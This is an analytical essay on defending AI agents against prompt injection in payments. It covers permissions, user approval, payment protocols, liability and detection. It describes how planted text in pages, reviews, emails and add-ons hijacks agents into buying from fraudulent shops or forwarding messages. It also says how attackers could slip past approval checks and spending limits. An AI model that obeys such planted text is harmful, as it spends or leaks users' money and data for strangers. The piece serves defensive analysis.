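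As hosted agents improve, attackers may turn to agents that people run on their own computers, whose owners have to install a safer model themselves. Suppose ready-made attack text succeeded 10.4% of the time against self-run agents, as it did in tests on Qwen3.6-35B, and 1% of the time against hosted ones, and that every hijack was worth the same. Self-run agents would then bring in half of an attacker's income if they made up about 9% of all agents. If updates reduced the hosted rate to 0.1%, self-run agents would bring in half the income with a share of only 1%. At that share, the updates would still have cut the attacker's total income by about 80%.

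### Permissions

Browser sandboxes limited what an exploit could do after it had worked. David C recommends similar limits for agents, enforced by fixed rules that don't depend on a language model's judgement. Without these limits, a developer should plan for the worst case, in which anyone who can plant text can directly use all the agent's tools.

David C mentions a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model reads text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so an agent that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This rule would have stopped the attack in which OpenAI's agent sent a resignation letter. But it would also stop an agent from answering a customer's question without help from the user.

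Developers can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the email and returns only a limited kind of answer, such as a date or a price. The second decides what to do with the answer without ever seeing the email. Planted text could still produce a false price, but causing a money transfer would be much harder. This arrangement works well for an agent that compares flights, but poorly for requests such as "do what this email asks", which require the agent to take instructions from the email.

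In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, restricting what an agent may do left only 2.6–8.3% of old attacks working. The same reduction would cut the income in the example above from $5,000 a month to between $130 and $415. At $130, an attacker couldn't cover the $150 price of the tool even if exposures were free. Attackers who adapted their text would probably do better.

Limiting an agent's permissions can also make it less useful. OpenAI recommends using Atlas without logging in to websites unless the task requires an account. An agent that isn't logged in can compare kettles, but it can't check the user's orders or use a saved delivery address. OpenAI also advises users to give the agent specific tasks instead of telling it to review their email and take whatever action is needed, although not having to deal with email is one reason to have an agent. Training the model to resist attacks may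 reduce its usefulness less. Google reports that it made Gemini more resistant without making it less efficient at ordinary work, but gives no figures.

If developers restrict agents, attackers can choose actions that the agents can still take. The criminals behind the October 2026 invoice emails wanted agents to forward a message, which many office assistants must be allowed to do for their work. Attackers can also get an agent that can't buy anything to recommend their product.

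### User approval

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment service for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment. OpenAI has started with US subscribers to its Pro plan.

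A user should find it easy to reject a gift card they never asked for. It is harder to notice that a hijacked agent has chosen a fraudulent shop, because the items and the price may be exactly what the user wanted.

People may also stop checking approval requests carefully, because so few would be malicious. In the middle estimate for 2027, each agent reads one attack a year, and 1% of these attacks succeed. If the average user approved 100 purchases a year, only one approval request in 10,000 would be malicious, even if every hijack led to a purchase.

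Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes Visa executive Forestell as saying that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that people won't keep approving every purchase, and shouldn't, because an agent that always has to ask only makes checkout faster.

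An agent could ask the user to approve only riskier purchases. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. Suppose 5% of purchases led to a pause, and these included 80% of the fraudulent ones. The user would see far fewer approval requests, and one in 625 would be for a fraudulent purchase instead of one in 10,000. The other 20% of fraudulent purchases would go through unchecked, so attackers would have a reason to keep them small and ordinary.

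### Limits on payments

Technology companies and card networks introduced several systems for agent payments in 2025 and 2026. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes three of them, which the table compares with ChatGPT Wallet.

| System | What it controls | What a hijacked agent could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approves each purchase, and the merchant receives a substitute card number | Propose a plausible purchase from a fraudulent shop |
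| Agentic Commerce Protocol (Stripe and OpenAI) | Each payment token works for only one merchant and one total | Choose the wrong merchant in the first place |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Digital signatures tie the payment to the user's request and the contents of the basket | Fill the basket with something that fits a vague request |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Merchants can verify the agent, and the system rejects spending beyond the user's limits | Spend within the limits |

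These systems make it harder to steal a card number and use it elsewhere. FBT Gibbons adds that Google's signatures help against injections that change the purchase while the agent passes it to the merchant. They help less if planted text misled the agent earlier. Wagman points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in the user's interest.

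Checks on the agent's identity have the same weakness, because a hijacked agent is still the user's real agent. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise signed requests from its agents. Pogorelec notes that fraud filters may otherwise block legitimate purchases. The signatures protect honest shops from unknown bots, but a user whose agent has been sent to a fake shop needs a check on the merchant, such as how long it has traded and how many customers have complained.

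Spending limits directly reduce the income per hijack. If a limit cut that income from $50 to $10, an attacker who buys visits would need five times as large a share of agents to break even. But the limit would have to be very low to stop the scam that asked agents for $3.

Delaying payouts also works against attacks that take small payments. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a payment company pays a new seller after two weeks, by which time half of the victims have complained and been refunded. The seller keeps at most half of the income. If the company waited 60 days and 90% of victims had been refunded by then, the seller would keep at most a tenth. Honest new shops would also have to wait for their money, so a payment company might use long delays only for sellers with many agent customers and no trading history.

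None of this helps much if the agent pays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly without a person. The system gives the customer no right to reverse a payment. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze money, but usually only when a court or the police request it. The software that controls the agent's wallet therefore has to apply any limit or delay before the transfer.

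An attacker who keeps all of a stablecoin payment earns twice as much as from a card payment of the same size if they keep only half of the latter. They would still earn less overall from stablecoins than from cards if fewer than half as many agents could pay with stablecoins. Attackers could also turn to stealing passwords and private documents or biasing agents' recommendations, which spending limits don't affect.

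### Who bears the loss when an agent pays a thief?

A company has more reason to prevent theft if it has to cover the losses. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the bank that issued a card generally refunds the customer first. The bank can then pass the loss to the merchant's payment company, and from there to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the payment was properly authorised. If the merchant was a thief who has disappeared, the payment company bears the loss, so it has a reason to investigate new sellers.

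Better records of agent purchases could weaken this incentive. A fraudulent shop that received an order from a hijacked agent might be able to use them to prove that the user's own agent placed it. If that counted as authorisation, the shop could keep the money and the user would bear the loss.

Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles disputed payments for merchants, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for what their agent provider does. The rules don't add a procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish, a newsletter, quotes a passage that makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog post from before the October rules, says Visa has confirmed that its guarantee against unauthorised charges covers purchases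 by agents. Both statements could be true if the guarantee covers card misuse by strangers and the new rule covers purchases by the user's own agent. A hijacked agent belongs to the user but acts for a stranger, so either the guarantee or the new rule could apply.

American law is no clearer. Goodwin writes that the law presumes a debit card payment or bank transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent their login details, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Credit card customers have a better chance of getting their money back, because they can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Chargeflow considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to pay. Both mainly discuss agents that make bad purchases, and a court might treat an agent following a thief's instructions differently.

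If each hijack cost the victim $50 and 1% of agents were hijacked in a year, the expected loss would be 50 cents per user, which is too little for most people to spend time preventing. A company with 10 million users that had to refund their losses would lose $5 million a year, so it would save money by halving the attacks' success rate for less than $2.5 million a year.

Wagman proposes placing the loss on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Card networks once gave shops and banks a strong reason to adopt chip cards by making whichever had not done so pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. For hijacked agents, the cheapest prevention may come from the agent's developer, which can reduce the attack's success rate, and the thief's payment company, which can reduce the thief's income by refusing suspicious sellers. Making them share the loss would give both a reason to act. Wagman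 doubts they will agree to this voluntarily, because every company that helps write the rules would prefer someone else to pay.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had offered to bear the losses from some mistaken purchases by registered agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will cover charges that result from "AI agent error" if the agent has sent it proof of what the customer wanted. It's unclear whether a hijack counts as an error. If it does, American Express will have a reason to refuse to register agents that are easy to hijack.

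Governments have only begun to consider the question. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, the UK government asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agent payments. Chargeflow reports that in November the European Commission proposed letting consumers choose whether an agent must ask them about every purchase, some purchases or none, and keep their consumer rights whichever they chose. An agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment for proposing a purchase. This could expose paid recommendations, but not those that an outsider had secretly planted in the agent's memory.

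### Screening pages, ads and add-ons

Search companies and ad networks can raise the cost of exposures that would otherwise be almost free. Suppose an attacker spends $20 to create a page and get it into search results. If 10,000 agents read the page before the search company removes it, each exposure costs the attacker 0.2 cents. If only 1,000 do, each costs 2 cents. With a 1% success rate and $1.25 per hijack, an exposure earns 1.25 cents on average, so removing the page earlier would turn a profit into a loss.

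Removing every page with suspicious wording would hide many harmless ones. About half of the matches in the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues weren't instructions to AI systems. Even a filter that blocked only real instructions would have blocked more than a thousand other instructions for each attempt to steal information. Some website owners might not mind, since they had written their instructions to keep AI systems away.

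An agent's developer could instead show the model only what a person would see. Going by the compliance rates Khodayari and colleagues measured, switching from plain text to a snapshot of the displayed page would cut the attacker's income by about 70% without removing any pages. It would not protect against instructions in a visible product review.

Ad networks that use AI to review ads also have to protect the AI from hidden text like that in the scam Unit 42 found. They can reduce this risk by not letting the AI approve an ad on its own when the ad contains text that people can't see.

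Stores that distribute add-ons for agents can check each one before anyone installs it. Like Google's official Android store, such a store could have a low rate of malicious add-ons and still be the main way they spread, because so many people use it. Stricter review would raise the attacker's development costs, especially if the store also checked updates, since an attacker could submit a harmless add-on and make it malicious later.

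Attackers who can't get pages or add-ons past these checks can still use email and calendar invitations. Mail providers can filter those too, but a message meant for a few hundred people gives them much less evidence for detecting an attack than a public page does.

### Detection across many users

Only the company that runs an agent can see what the agent does after reading a page. If thousands of agents read the same review and some then try to buy an unrelated gift card, the company can conclude that the review is malicious without understanding how its wording manipulates them. Repeated text alone would be a poor sign of an attack, because every visitor to a popular shop reads the same pages.

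Early detection can make a new attack unprofitable. An attacker who has no other costs recovers the cost of developing an attack after reaching

cost of the attack ÷ (s·v)

agents. For a $100 attack with a 1% success rate and $1.25 per hijack, that is 8,000 agents. If the company blocks the attack before then, the attacker loses money. At $10 per hijack, it would have to act within the first 1,000 agents, among which there would be only about ten hijacks to notice. Profitable attacks are therefore the hardest to stop in time.

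Failed attacks can provide an earlier warning. David C recommends recording what an agent reads and does, and investigating failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Attackers can avoid some of this scrutiny by practising on an open-weight model first. The records would also contain private emails and purchases, so a company that kept them would have to protect them from thieves.

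Companies could detect attacks sooner if they shared what they found. Otherwise an attacker whom one company has blocked can reuse the text against another company's agents. An agreement between Meta and OpenAI alone would cover almost nine tenths of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October 2026. It wouldn't cover agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can watch for the same attack on many users.

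If all of these defences worked, many criminals would probably go back to deceiving people, as they did when browser exploits became less useful. They might use the agent's safeguards to do this, for example by sending the user a fake request to approve a purchase. An attacker who earned $1,850 a month from agents and could earn $1,500 from people would lose only $350 by switching. The agents' users would be safer, but the total amount stolen might hardly change.
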